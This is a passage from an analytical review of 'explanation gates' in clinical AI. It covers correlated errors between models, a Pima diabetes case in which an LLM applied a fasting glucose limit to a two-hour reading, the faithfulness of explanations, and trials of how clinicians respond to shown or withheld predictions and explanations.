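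*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) is less reassuring, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reproduced 3,390 of 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations with language models. They reproduced 3% of the mistakes in lifestyle advice and 74% of those in patient safety and triage, where a shared mistake could do the most harm. Some later models answered correctly where their predecessors had failed, so a hospital would need to measure shared errors again after every model update.

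### One model that agrees with itself

An easier check is to ask one model the same question many times and count how often the answer repeats. This measures how stable the answer is, but a model can repeat an error it learned in training every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected by asking a model each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. Some of the stability came from the models' tendency to avoid option D whatever it contained.

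GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its 48% is not a reliable estimate for current models. In a smaller check with newer models, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding also notes that some questions appear to have wrong reference answers, which would inflate all of these rates.

Small models also give consistent but wrong answers to medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An agreement threshold that is tolerable for routine questions could therefore be disastrous for difficult ones. Of the models tested in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source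 Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 changed its answers least when researchers reworded clinical questions, but it was also the least accurate.

### What a mismatch is worth

Agreement is still some evidence that a prediction is correct. In Ding's data, questions with more self-agreement had more correct answers for every combination of model, prompt and question set, although the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. In the diabetes test, the forest was right more often when the language model agreed with it than when it did not.

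A mismatch supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If two models give one patient different labels and only one label can be true, at least one model is wrong, however correlated their errors are. Engineers have long used this fact. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which compare the outputs of two programs and disconnect if the outputs stay too far apart, leaving the crew to land with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs differed. A decision gate applies the same idea when it sends mismatches to a person.

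In two studies, disagreement missed most errors. Mismatches in the diabetes test flagged 18% of patients and caught about 28% of the forest's errors, while flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18%. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 openly available language models and found that disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. They read the models' judgements from their internal activations, so the figure may not carry over to written answers.

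### Which differences between models help

Eckhardt and Lee's derivation can also guide the choice of a second model. If different methods produce the two models, each has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the joint error rate becomes p₁p₂ plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. A difference between the models lowers error correlation only if it changes which patients each model is likely to get wrong.

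Giving two models different styles of prompt seems to do little to reduce the errors they share. In Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, models with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than models with different styles.

Choosing a second model from another family can lower the correlation between the two models' errors, but not reliably. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found a lower correlation across families in one dataset and a higher one in another. Even when the correlation falls, joint error, where both models are wrong on the same case, may not. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only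 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of joint error in their data, and the rest depends on how accurate the models are.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one lowers the correlation most. Hossain and colleagues found an average of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. As a rough illustration, suppose two models with that correlation are 92% and 66% accurate. When they agreed, they would be right about 94% of the time, much like two frontier models, but they would agree on only 65% of cases instead of 94%. Disagreements would reveal 55% of the strong model's errors, compared with 40% if the second model were also a frontier model, but more than five times as many patients would need review. That might suit a clinic with plenty of specialists and few patients.

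Differences in architecture and training data may do little to make two models' errors independent. In the diabetes test, a random forest trained on patient records and a language model trained on text had an error correlation of about 0.55, close to the figure for the three frontier language models. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and 154 patients is a small sample, but the models' shared inputs may have mattered more than how they were built.

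The co-training condition calls for separate inputs. Farajiamiri and colleagues tested the opposite by giving all 34 models the same retrieved report on each radiology question. The shared report made the models more accurate on average but also more likely to fail together. The average share of models with the right answer rose from 74% to 81%, and the median size of the majority grew from 85% to 97% of the models. But on 11 of the 169 questions, more models agreed on a wrong answer, and the share of questions that few models got right rose from 9% to 11%.

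For diabetes, a second model might use the clinical notes while the classifier uses the measurements. None of these studies tried such a split on patients, so its effect on the correlation between the models' errors is unknown. The split would also change the design, since both models are meant to work from the same patient data. And if the notes contain information that the measurements lack, the developers would have to explain why the classifier shouldn't use the notes too.

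## Does a matching label make the explanation right?

A doctor reading the second model's explanation may want to know whether the classifier's label is right, whether the reasons given are medically sound, and whether the classifier used those reasons. A match between the two models' labels doesn't test any of these directly, but it is some evidence that the label is right. It is evidence that the reasons are sound only because a model with the right label is more likely to have good reasons for it. It isn't evidence that the classifier used those reasons, because the second model has no access to how the classifier works.

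### A glucose reading of 187

For the 36-year-old woman in Mannocci and colleagues' example, the matching label was correct. The explanation gives a normal range for blood glucose of 70 to 99 mg/dL and a prediabetes range of 110 to 125. It bases its diagnosis of diabetes on her single reading of 187, which is above both ranges.

Those ranges apply to blood taken after a fast, and hers was not. According to the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the documentation that accompanies the data, the glucose column records the level two hours into an oral glucose tolerance test, in which the patient drinks a measured dose of sugar. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets different limits for the two tests:

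| | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Two hours after the drink (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | below 100 | below 140 |
| Prediabetes | 100–125 | 140–199 |
| Diabetes | 126 or more | 200 or more |

A fasting level of 187 would be far into the diabetic range, but a two-hour level of 187 means prediabetes.

The reference label doesn't mean that she had diabetes at the time either. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Smith and colleagues, in their 1988 forecasting study, used only examinations at which a woman's tolerance test did not show diabetes. They labelled an examination "diabetes" if she was diagnosed within five years, and "no diabetes" if a test five or more years later still found none. They dropped examinations followed by a diagnosis within one year, because those cases might be too easy to forecast. The data fit this account, since the highest glucose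 value in the file is 199, just below the diagnostic limit. The woman in the example therefore had prediabetes when she took the test, and developed diabetes between one and five years later.

Her label is right, but the reason given for it is wrong. Her glucose is high, which is a good reason to expect diabetes, but the error could still change what the doctor does. A patient who has diabetes needs treatment, while a patient with prediabetes needs help to avoid it, and the American Diabetes Association notes that the evidence for prevention comes mainly from people with raised two-hour readings like hers. Even if 187 were a fasting level, a doctor would normally need a second abnormal result to diagnose diabetes.

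The same reasoning would also fail on other patients. A two-hour reading between 126 and 139 is normal, but the same number would count as diabetes on the fasting scale. Perhaps 15% of the women in the dataset have readings in this range.

The mistake comes only partly from Mixtral, the language model. Mannocci and colleagues ask in their prompt whether the patient has diabetes, not whether she will develop it, and their table of her measurements lists the value only as "Glucose". The dataset's documentation makes the mistake easy, because it describes the label as showing signs of diabetes and leaves out the rule that every woman tested negative at the start. LSTbook's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (2025), a later description of the same data, defines the label more clearly as whether the woman developed diabetes during a five-year follow-up.

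The library did not prevent the error. Mannocci and colleagues argue that references to retrieved documents let a doctor check the explanation. This explanation lists four documents as relevant, one of them an entry titled "Mean", apparently about the statistical average. It also includes a statement that the documents "do not give specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes". A doctor who read that sentence carefully would have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but the gate compares only the labels.

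### A model that already knows the prediction

Mannocci and colleagues' context-explanation prompt includes the forest's label, while their "classifier and XAI" prompt withholds it.

If the forest had wrongly labelled the woman "no diabetes", Mixtral would probably still have written a fluent paragraph in response to the context-explanation prompt. It might have mentioned her unremarkable blood pressure and her thin skin fold, which LIME counts slightly against diabetes. The prompt allows caveats, but it doesn't tell Mixtral to check whether the prediction is right.

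Bayes' rule shows why such a paragraph cannot serve as a check:

Odds that the label is right, given support = prior odds × P(support if right) / P(support if wrong)

A model that nearly always supports the label it receives will match correct and wrong labels at almost the same rate, so a match barely changes the odds that the label is correct. With the prompt that withholds the label, a match is weak evidence that the label is correct. The module matched about 85% of the forest's correct labels and 72% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is about 1.2, so a match raises the odds from roughly 3:1 to 3.6:1, or the probability from 75% to 78%.

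The prompt that includes the label also includes LIME's features, so the resulting paragraph can describe the forest's behaviour, as far as LIME describes it correctly. The independent prompt gives Mixtral no information about the forest. A developer who wants both a second opinion and an explanation of the classifier therefore needs two paragraphs, and the doctor needs to know which is which.

### Correct diagnoses with flawed reasoning

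Physicians who grade language models' reasoning often find errors in it even when the final answer is correct. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. They prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step. Nine physicians graded each part while able to see the official answers.

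GPT-4V chose the right answer for 81.6% of the questions, but 35.5% of those right answers came with an explanation that was flawed in at least one part. It misread the image in 27.2% of the right answers, reasoned badly in 12.4% and recalled medical knowledge wrongly in 8.9%. In one case it correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not attribute two skin lesions, shown from different angles, to the same disease. In another it picked the right eye condition but gave no sound reason for excluding a similar one with a very different cause.

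Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across specialties. This could partly reflect differences between the specialties, but if the pattern holds more generally, doctors who most need a second opinion are also the least able to recognize when it is flawed.

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023) also found that the number of explanations judged faulty depends heavily on who judges them. Three doctors reviewed explanations for diagnoses, and all three accepted the diagnoses themselves. At least two doctors faulted the explanation in only 4–5% of cases, but at least one did in 27–30%. When only one doctor objected, that doctor often had a valid concern that the other two had missed.

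Newer models do better, although the studies are hard to compare. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports reasoning errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations across 17 models. The rate was 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5, and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Models rarely invented information. More often, they settled on a diagnosis too early or stopped looking once they had found one plausible answer. These rates include both right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often a correct diagnosis had bad reasoning behind it. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians reported that language models frequently gave correct diagnoses without adequate support. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most participating analysts missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not back the diagnosis with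 evidence.

Long explanations give a model more chances to make a mistake. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but about 68% of its reasoning traces contained clinically incorrect steps. The survey also reports that for most leading models, about 90% of reasoning steps are consistent with medical knowledge. If errors were independent and each explanation had ten steps, 65% of explanations would contain at least one wrong step (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Many of those steps would not affect the diagnosis, so the model could still diagnose most cases correctly.

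The best evidence on the other side is *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten models on patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, using diagnoses and reasoning that specialist panels had agreed on for 300 cases. Each model's diagnosis and reasoning were scored separately from 1 to 5. Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the two scores correlated at 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this rules out superficial pattern-matching.

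That conclusion is probably too strong. Three language models did most of the scoring with access to the panel's diagnosis, and they may have graded reasoning generously when the diagnosis was correct. Reasoning also had to resemble the panel's to score well, which is hard when it argues for another disease. Still, the study gives good reason to think that sound reasoning is more common with correct diagnoses than with wrong ones.

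Requiring matching labels can therefore improve the explanations a doctor sees, but only a little if it barely improves the accuracy of the labels. In the diabetes test, the module's labels were right for 71% of all patients and 78% of those who passed the gate. Suppose, using invented rates, that its reasons are sound for 90% of its correct labels and 20% of its wrong ones. The share of sound explanations would then rise from about 70% without the gate to 75% with it.

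### The same prediction from different logic

Even a medically perfect explanation may not describe how the classifier reached its prediction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes why a particular model made its prediction. The module's paragraph could therefore correctly explain why Mixtral output "diabetes" but be wrong about how the forest reached its prediction.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Kamal, Talbert and colleagues (2026) compared the logic of a random forest and XGBoost, both trained on a large set of trauma-triage records. XGBoost also combines decision trees, but it builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The two models were about equally accurate but relied on different logic. Each model's explanations stayed stable when the researchers altered its training data, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. If two tree-based models trained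 on the same records can differ this much, there is little reason to expect a random forest and a language model to rely on the same logic.

Language models also differ from one another in how they reason about the same case. In the tests for *RareLens* (2026), a system for diagnosing and managing rare diseases, models estimated patients' risk and gave their reasons. The researchers found an average of six distinct lines of reasoning per case, and any two models followed the same one in fewer than 25% of cases. The models often gave different risk scores too, so some of the variety in their reasons reflects different conclusions.

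To test whether an explanation is faithful to a classifier, a developer has to change the input. If the explanation attributes the forest's label to glucose, the developer can lower the woman's glucose to 110, keep everything else the same and run the forest again. If the label stays "diabetes", her glucose was not decisive. It probably was decisive, because LIME gives glucose by far the largest weight. The module's paragraph may therefore be right about which measurement mattered most to the forest, but only by coincidence.

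The module's explanation may not even reflect how it chose its own label. Roughly 40% of the women in the dataset have glucose readings above 125. If the module had labelled all of them diabetic, as its explanation for this patient implies, it would have given that label to about 40% of the test patients, rather than the roughly 32% it did. The test set is small and the other measurements may explain some of the gap, but Mixtral probably did not apply the rule it gave here to every patient.

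*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, focuses on the reasoning that a response expresses, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A high score on such a scheme means that the argument is medically sound, but does not show how the model reached its label.

### Comparing reasons as well as labels

A stricter gate could require the two models to cite the same evidence. One simple score is

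S = b × M + (1 − b) × E

M is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. E is the overlap in evidence, the number of features that both explanations cite divided by the number that either cites. The developer chooses b, between 0 and 1, to set how much the label counts. The software shows the explanation only if S reaches a threshold t.

For the woman with the reading of 187, LIME's three largest features are glucose, body mass index and age, while the module uses only glucose. Only one of the three features matches, so E is 0.33. With b = 0.5, S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67. A threshold of 0.75 would hide the explanation, and a threshold of 0.6 would show it.

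The result depends on choices that have little to do with medicine:

| Features compared | Overlap E | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's top feature; the one the module relies on | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| LIME's top three; the one the module relies on | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| LIME's top three; all eight the module mentions | 3/8 | 0.69 |

When the labels match, an explanation passes if the overlap E is at least (t − b) / (1 − b), which is one half when b = 0.5 and t = 0.75. If b is at least t, a matching label is enough by itself. The threshold t must exceed 1 − b, or an explanation for the opposite label could pass on overlap alone.

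No version of this score detects the actual mistake, which is that the module used a fasting glucose limit of 125 although the forest learned from two-hour readings. LIME's cut-off is 139, close to where prediabetes begins on the two-hour test. Both explanations rank glucose first, which Mannocci and colleagues treat as a good sign, but this agreement doesn't show whether the cut-offs match. This patient's reading of 187 is above both, so the two rules give the same result here, but they would give different results for a woman with a reading of 130. A gate could detect such differences by running both models on altered copies of the record, though this would require extra computation for every patient. Mannocci and colleagues leave the alignment between explanations for future work.

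An overlap score also needs a reliable account of the classifier's reasons, and different explanation methods can give different accounts. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared SHAP, the coefficients of a regression model and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method for neural networks, using records from two Queensland hospitals. The models predicted either whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days or whether an adult on a ward would deteriorate in the next eight hours. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two methods have in common. Another, rank agreement, also requires the features to have the same rank in both.

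Agreement between the explanation methods was generally poor to moderate. For deterioration, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition shared only two of their top five features, oxygen saturation and the number of recorded vital signs, giving a feature agreement of 0.4. Only the number of vital signs held the same position on both lists, giving a rank agreement of 0.2. Level of consciousness ranked first on one list and was missing from the other.

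The study doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because regression coefficients and Deep Taylor Decomposition come from different models. It also covers features summed over all patients instead of individual cases. Even so, if a hospital replaced LIME with SHAP in the score above, different explanations might pass, although neither model had changed.

The overlap score also conflicts with giving the two models separate inputs so that they share fewer mistakes. With separate inputs, their explanations would have few or no features in common, so a gate that required overlap would hide most of them.

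### Checking each claim against its source

Another kind of gate checks whether the explanation is true and ignores the classifier's reasons. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes how researchers labelled errors in thousands of reasoning steps. A GPT model with access to the correct answer first judged each step separately. Two graduate students then divided the questions between them, split the steps into single factual claims and looked up each claim in medical references. They reviewed every explanation with a wrong final answer and a random sample of the rest. A false statement, such as one giving the wrong blood-flow pattern for leg veins, counted as an error in itself, not merely because an earlier step was wrong.

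Checking each claim separately could still miss the error in the diabetes explanation. The explanation gives her reading correctly as 187 and is right that this is greater than 125. Its normal range is correct for a fasting test, and its prediabetes range is roughly correct, although the American Diabetes Association starts that range at 100. The mistake is the assumption that she had fasted, which the explanation never states.

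*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to catching this kind of error, because it scores the step from evidence to conclusion. On its five-point scale, an explanation gets a 2 if important conclusions do not follow adequately from the evidence, and a 1 if a fundamental error invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful management. A grader who knew which test the woman had taken would probably give the explanation one of those two scores, but one who saw only the word "Glucose" might give it a 4.

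A citation doesn't prove that the model used the source, either. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) found cases where models answered correctly but ignored the documents they had retrieved. A gate that checked only for a relevant citation would pass those answers.

Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), engineers at Cisco, built a gate of this stricter kind for Wi-Fi faults. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, they had language models diagnose connection problems from recorded network traffic. Their reliability score combines agreement between models, stability over repeated runs and the validity of the evidence. To check validity, the software confirms that each message the model cites exists in the recording and fits the diagnosis.

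On 87 recordings, a single run of one model scored 0.912 on a weighted F1 measure of evidence. A majority vote over several candidate diagnoses lowered the score to 0.842, because many candidates were a cautious "no issue" or "insufficient evidence". When another step compared every candidate with the recorded traffic and chose the best supported one, the score rose to 0.957.

The result may not carry over to medicine, because a patient's record may omit the fact that matters most, whereas a network recording either contains a particular message or doesn't. An explanation can also be wrong even when every citation is genuine. In one of Henry and colleagues' examples, a computer failed to look up a web address by a secure method and then succeeded by the ordinary one, but the language model cited real messages and concluded that the lookup had failed.

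Validated clinical rules offer a firmer standard where they exist. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a language model on fictional cases and checked its diagnoses against the Alvarado score, which estimates the likelihood of appendicitis from eight findings. Ordinary software extracted the findings from the text by keyword, so no language model could invent them. When findings were missing, the software calculated the range of possible scores. In one case the model was 70% confident of its diagnosis without any laboratory results, and a human annotator had marked the answer correct. The check flagged this case because the possible scores ran from 3 to 8, too wide a range to support a definite diagnosis. In another case one blood count was missing, but the check did not flag the diagnosis because even the lowest possible score, 7, indicated high risk.

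The same idea would have caught the diabetes error. Given "glucose 187" with no test named, a rule based on the American Diabetes Association's limits could return only "diabetes if fasting, prediabetes if two hours after the drink", and the software could hold back the explanation until someone specified the test. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (2024) applied broadly similar rules to the Pima data. It writes the measurement as G₁₂₀, for glucose at 120 minutes, which makes it hard to confuse with a fasting value. But many diagnoses have no validated rule, and where a simple rule is enough to make the diagnosis, the hospital may not need a language model to justify it.

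### An argument in its own right

All of this assumes that the doctor wants to know how the classifier reached its prediction. Some doctors may instead want a good argument about the patient. A physician asks a colleague for a second opinion because the colleague may notice something the physician missed, and doesn't expect the colleague's reasons to describe the physician's own thinking. Mannocci and colleagues make a modest version of this case by proposing that the module's explanations complement standard ones rather than replace them.

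Some evidence suggests that independent arguments can contribute something new. In Jin and colleagues' study, physicians working without reference materials missed 46 questions, and GPT-4V answered 36 of those correctly. On one question that every human group got wrong, GPT-4V connected a patient's tongue ulcer with the other symptoms and identified it as a rare complication of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. A doctor could check that connection against the patient and the textbooks without knowing how GPT-4V works, and it would hardly matter to her whether the connection matched another classifier's internal logic.

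I find no reason to reject this use, provided the screen identifies the argument correctly.

 

An explanation gate puts the explanation directly under the prediction, so a paragraph under "diabetes" looks like the classifier's reason for choosing that label. A doctor who reads it that way will think she knows how the classifier works. A heading could prevent this: "A separate model, which did not see the prediction above, chose the same label for these reasons." The paragraph about LIME's weights would need its own heading, labeling it as an approximate account of the classifier.

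Even with accurate headings, the woman's doctor would still read an argument that wrongly says a two-hour level of 187 means diabetes. The case for independent arguments therefore depends on checking their medical content.

It also weakens the case for the gate. If an argument is valuable because a doctor can judge it on its merits, its value does not depend on whether its conclusion matches the classifier's label.

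## How do clinicians respond when explanations are shown or withheld?

Showing doctors an independent argument is meant to let them judge it on its merits, and researchers can test whether they do. There appears to be no published trial of an explanation gate with clinicians. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that withheld predictions, and from trials in which some clinicians saw an explanation with every prediction while others saw the prediction alone. Any conclusions about a gate have to be inferred from these results.

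### Withheld predictions

Developers often estimate the benefit of withholding predictions by simulation. They record the decisions that clinicians and the AI model make separately, then calculate how well the two would do together. This assumes that clinicians who are told the software has no answer will decide as they would without the software. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in an experiment on acute respiratory failure.

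Jabbour and colleagues wrote 45 cases based on real patients, and each of the 259 clinicians worked through nine. For each patient, a clinician could prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination. Clinicians saw no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only those that passed a filter. The model made one prediction for each disease in each patient, 135 in total. The filter withheld 28 of them, on which the model's average accuracy was 10%.

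The results below cover only the treatment decisions for those 28 predictions. An unnecessary treatment is one given to a patient without the disease, and a missed treatment is one not given to a patient who has it.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

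Clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, which is an example of automation bias. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy to 55%, though Jabbour and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between 50% and 55%. The remaining gap of seven percentage points is not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is.

Withholding the model's wrong predictions helped only when the patient did not have the disease. In those cases the wrong prediction was usually a false alarm, and withholding it brought unnecessary treatments back to their level without AI. For patients with the disease, the wrong prediction was usually a low score, and clinicians missed as many treatments after reading "the model defers to you" as they did after reading that the disease was unlikely.

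Clinicians may have taken the deferral message as mild evidence against the disease, although each had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing one. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the software gives a high score for heart failure but defers on pneumonia. A clinician might prescribe diuretics, consider the breathlessness explained and forget the antibiotics. Neither explanation fits perfectly, because both predict fewer unnecessary treatments than without AI, and the rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed.

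Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training than physicians, reacted more strongly to the AI. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 18 points, and withholding those predictions recovered 13 of those points. Physicians lost 10 points and recovered only 2.

Previous experience with decision support may matter more. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. If the difference is real, a hospital could reduce the harm by training its staff before switching the software on.

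### A missing explanation

Jabbour and colleagues used ground truth to withhold wrong predictions, whereas an explanation gate hides only the explanation, so clinicians still see the classifier's label. In the diabetes test by Mannocci and colleagues, that label was wrong for about 39% of the patients whose explanation the gate would hide. Clinicians shown these wrong labels would probably respond more like the clinicians in the Jabbour study who saw wrong predictions, and made correct decisions only half the time, than like those who saw a deferral message.

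The gate would help if doctors took a missing explanation as a reason to doubt the label, but a study of skin cancer diagnosis gives some reason to think they won't. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how 116 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a prediction and an explanation. In the last phase, the screen also showed whether the classifier was confident. Clinicians' trust in the prediction averaged 6.95 when the classifier was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Their confidence in their own diagnosis fell slightly when the classifier was uncertain, from 7.82 to 7.69. If an explicit warning has so little effect, a missing explanation will probably have less.

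A missing explanation could even make a wrong label more convincing. Some of Jabbour and colleagues' participants may have read a missing explanation as a sign that nothing was wrong. If clinicians tend to do this, a doctor who sees "no diabetes" with no text below it, as in the output for ten women in the diabetes test, may feel reassured.

A trial could settle whether clinicians respond differently to an empty space than to a notice that a second model disagreed, by randomly assigning them to see one or the other. It would need to count missed diagnoses separately from false alarms, because overall accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not show most of the effects of deferral.

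### Explanations compared with a bare prediction

Trials of explanations often compare clinicians who saw a prediction with an explanation to clinicians who had no AI, so the measured benefit of the explanation includes the benefit of the prediction itself. For an explanation gate, the useful comparison is between clinicians who see a prediction with an explanation and clinicians who see only the prediction.

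Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case, and asked for a free-text diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

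Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The ranked list raised accuracy by 2.5 points over no AI, which is not statistically significant.

Part of the gain came from better diagnoses by GPT-4, which was right on 80% of the cases when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked for a bare diagnosis. To isolate the effect of showing the reasoning, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with a bare diagnosis, but the effect of the reasoning was not significant. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

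In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning adopted its wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw a bare diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning therefore did not make them better at rejecting mistakes than seeing the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with the ranked list.

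The quality of the reasoning hardly mattered either. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time when it was flawed. This is reassuring for diagnostic accuracy, but it suggests that many doctors would accept "diabetes" for the woman with a glucose reading of 187 without objecting to the use of a fasting limit.

In an earlier trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and several of the same colleagues found that explanations made little difference to clinicians' accuracy. They gave 457 hospital clinicians similar respiratory cases, and the explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

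The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful explanation should expose this kind of fault, but clinicians who saw the explanations still did much worse than they had without AI. A sentence stating that the model had relied on the patient's bones might have made the fault easier to notice than a highlighted patch did, but the trial did not include one.

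### Trust without much gain in accuracy

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the explanations named features that dermatologists use themselves and marked them on the image. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the prediction alone. It reached 73.2% when explanations were added, but this further gain was not statistically significant. With explanations, clinicians' trust in the predictions rose by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. They also agreed with 68% of the AI's wrong predictions, up from 63% without explanations, although that increase could be due to chance.

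A later eye-tracking study of 76 participants had more encouraging results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that explanations significantly improved accuracy over predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to experience, whereas in the earlier study more experienced clinicians gained slightly more.

Chanda and colleagues also checked whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it gave the same reasons as they did. Using only images on which the clinician and the AI had reached the same diagnosis, they measured how much the features cited by each overlapped. The rank correlation between this overlap and trust was 0.087, which is statistically significant but very small. Agreement on the diagnosis itself mattered far more, with trust averaging 7.55 when the clinician and the AI agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed.

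On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in reasons was 0.27 between a clinician and the AI, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion. If the stricter gate, which compares reasons as well as labels, required much more overlap than this, it would hide explanations that differ from the classifier no more than one dermatologist differs from another. It would also do little to increase trust.

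### Lay people and primary care physicians

The clearest evidence that explanations can do harm comes from people with no medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 623 of them to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

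| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction alone | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Over all 12 images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The misleading explanations rarely described features that were not there. In one case the AI labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between its two halves. A lay person could see in the photograph that the mole was uneven and feel that she had checked the claim. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

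The same team gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and seeing a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between the two is not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that physicians need the explanation.

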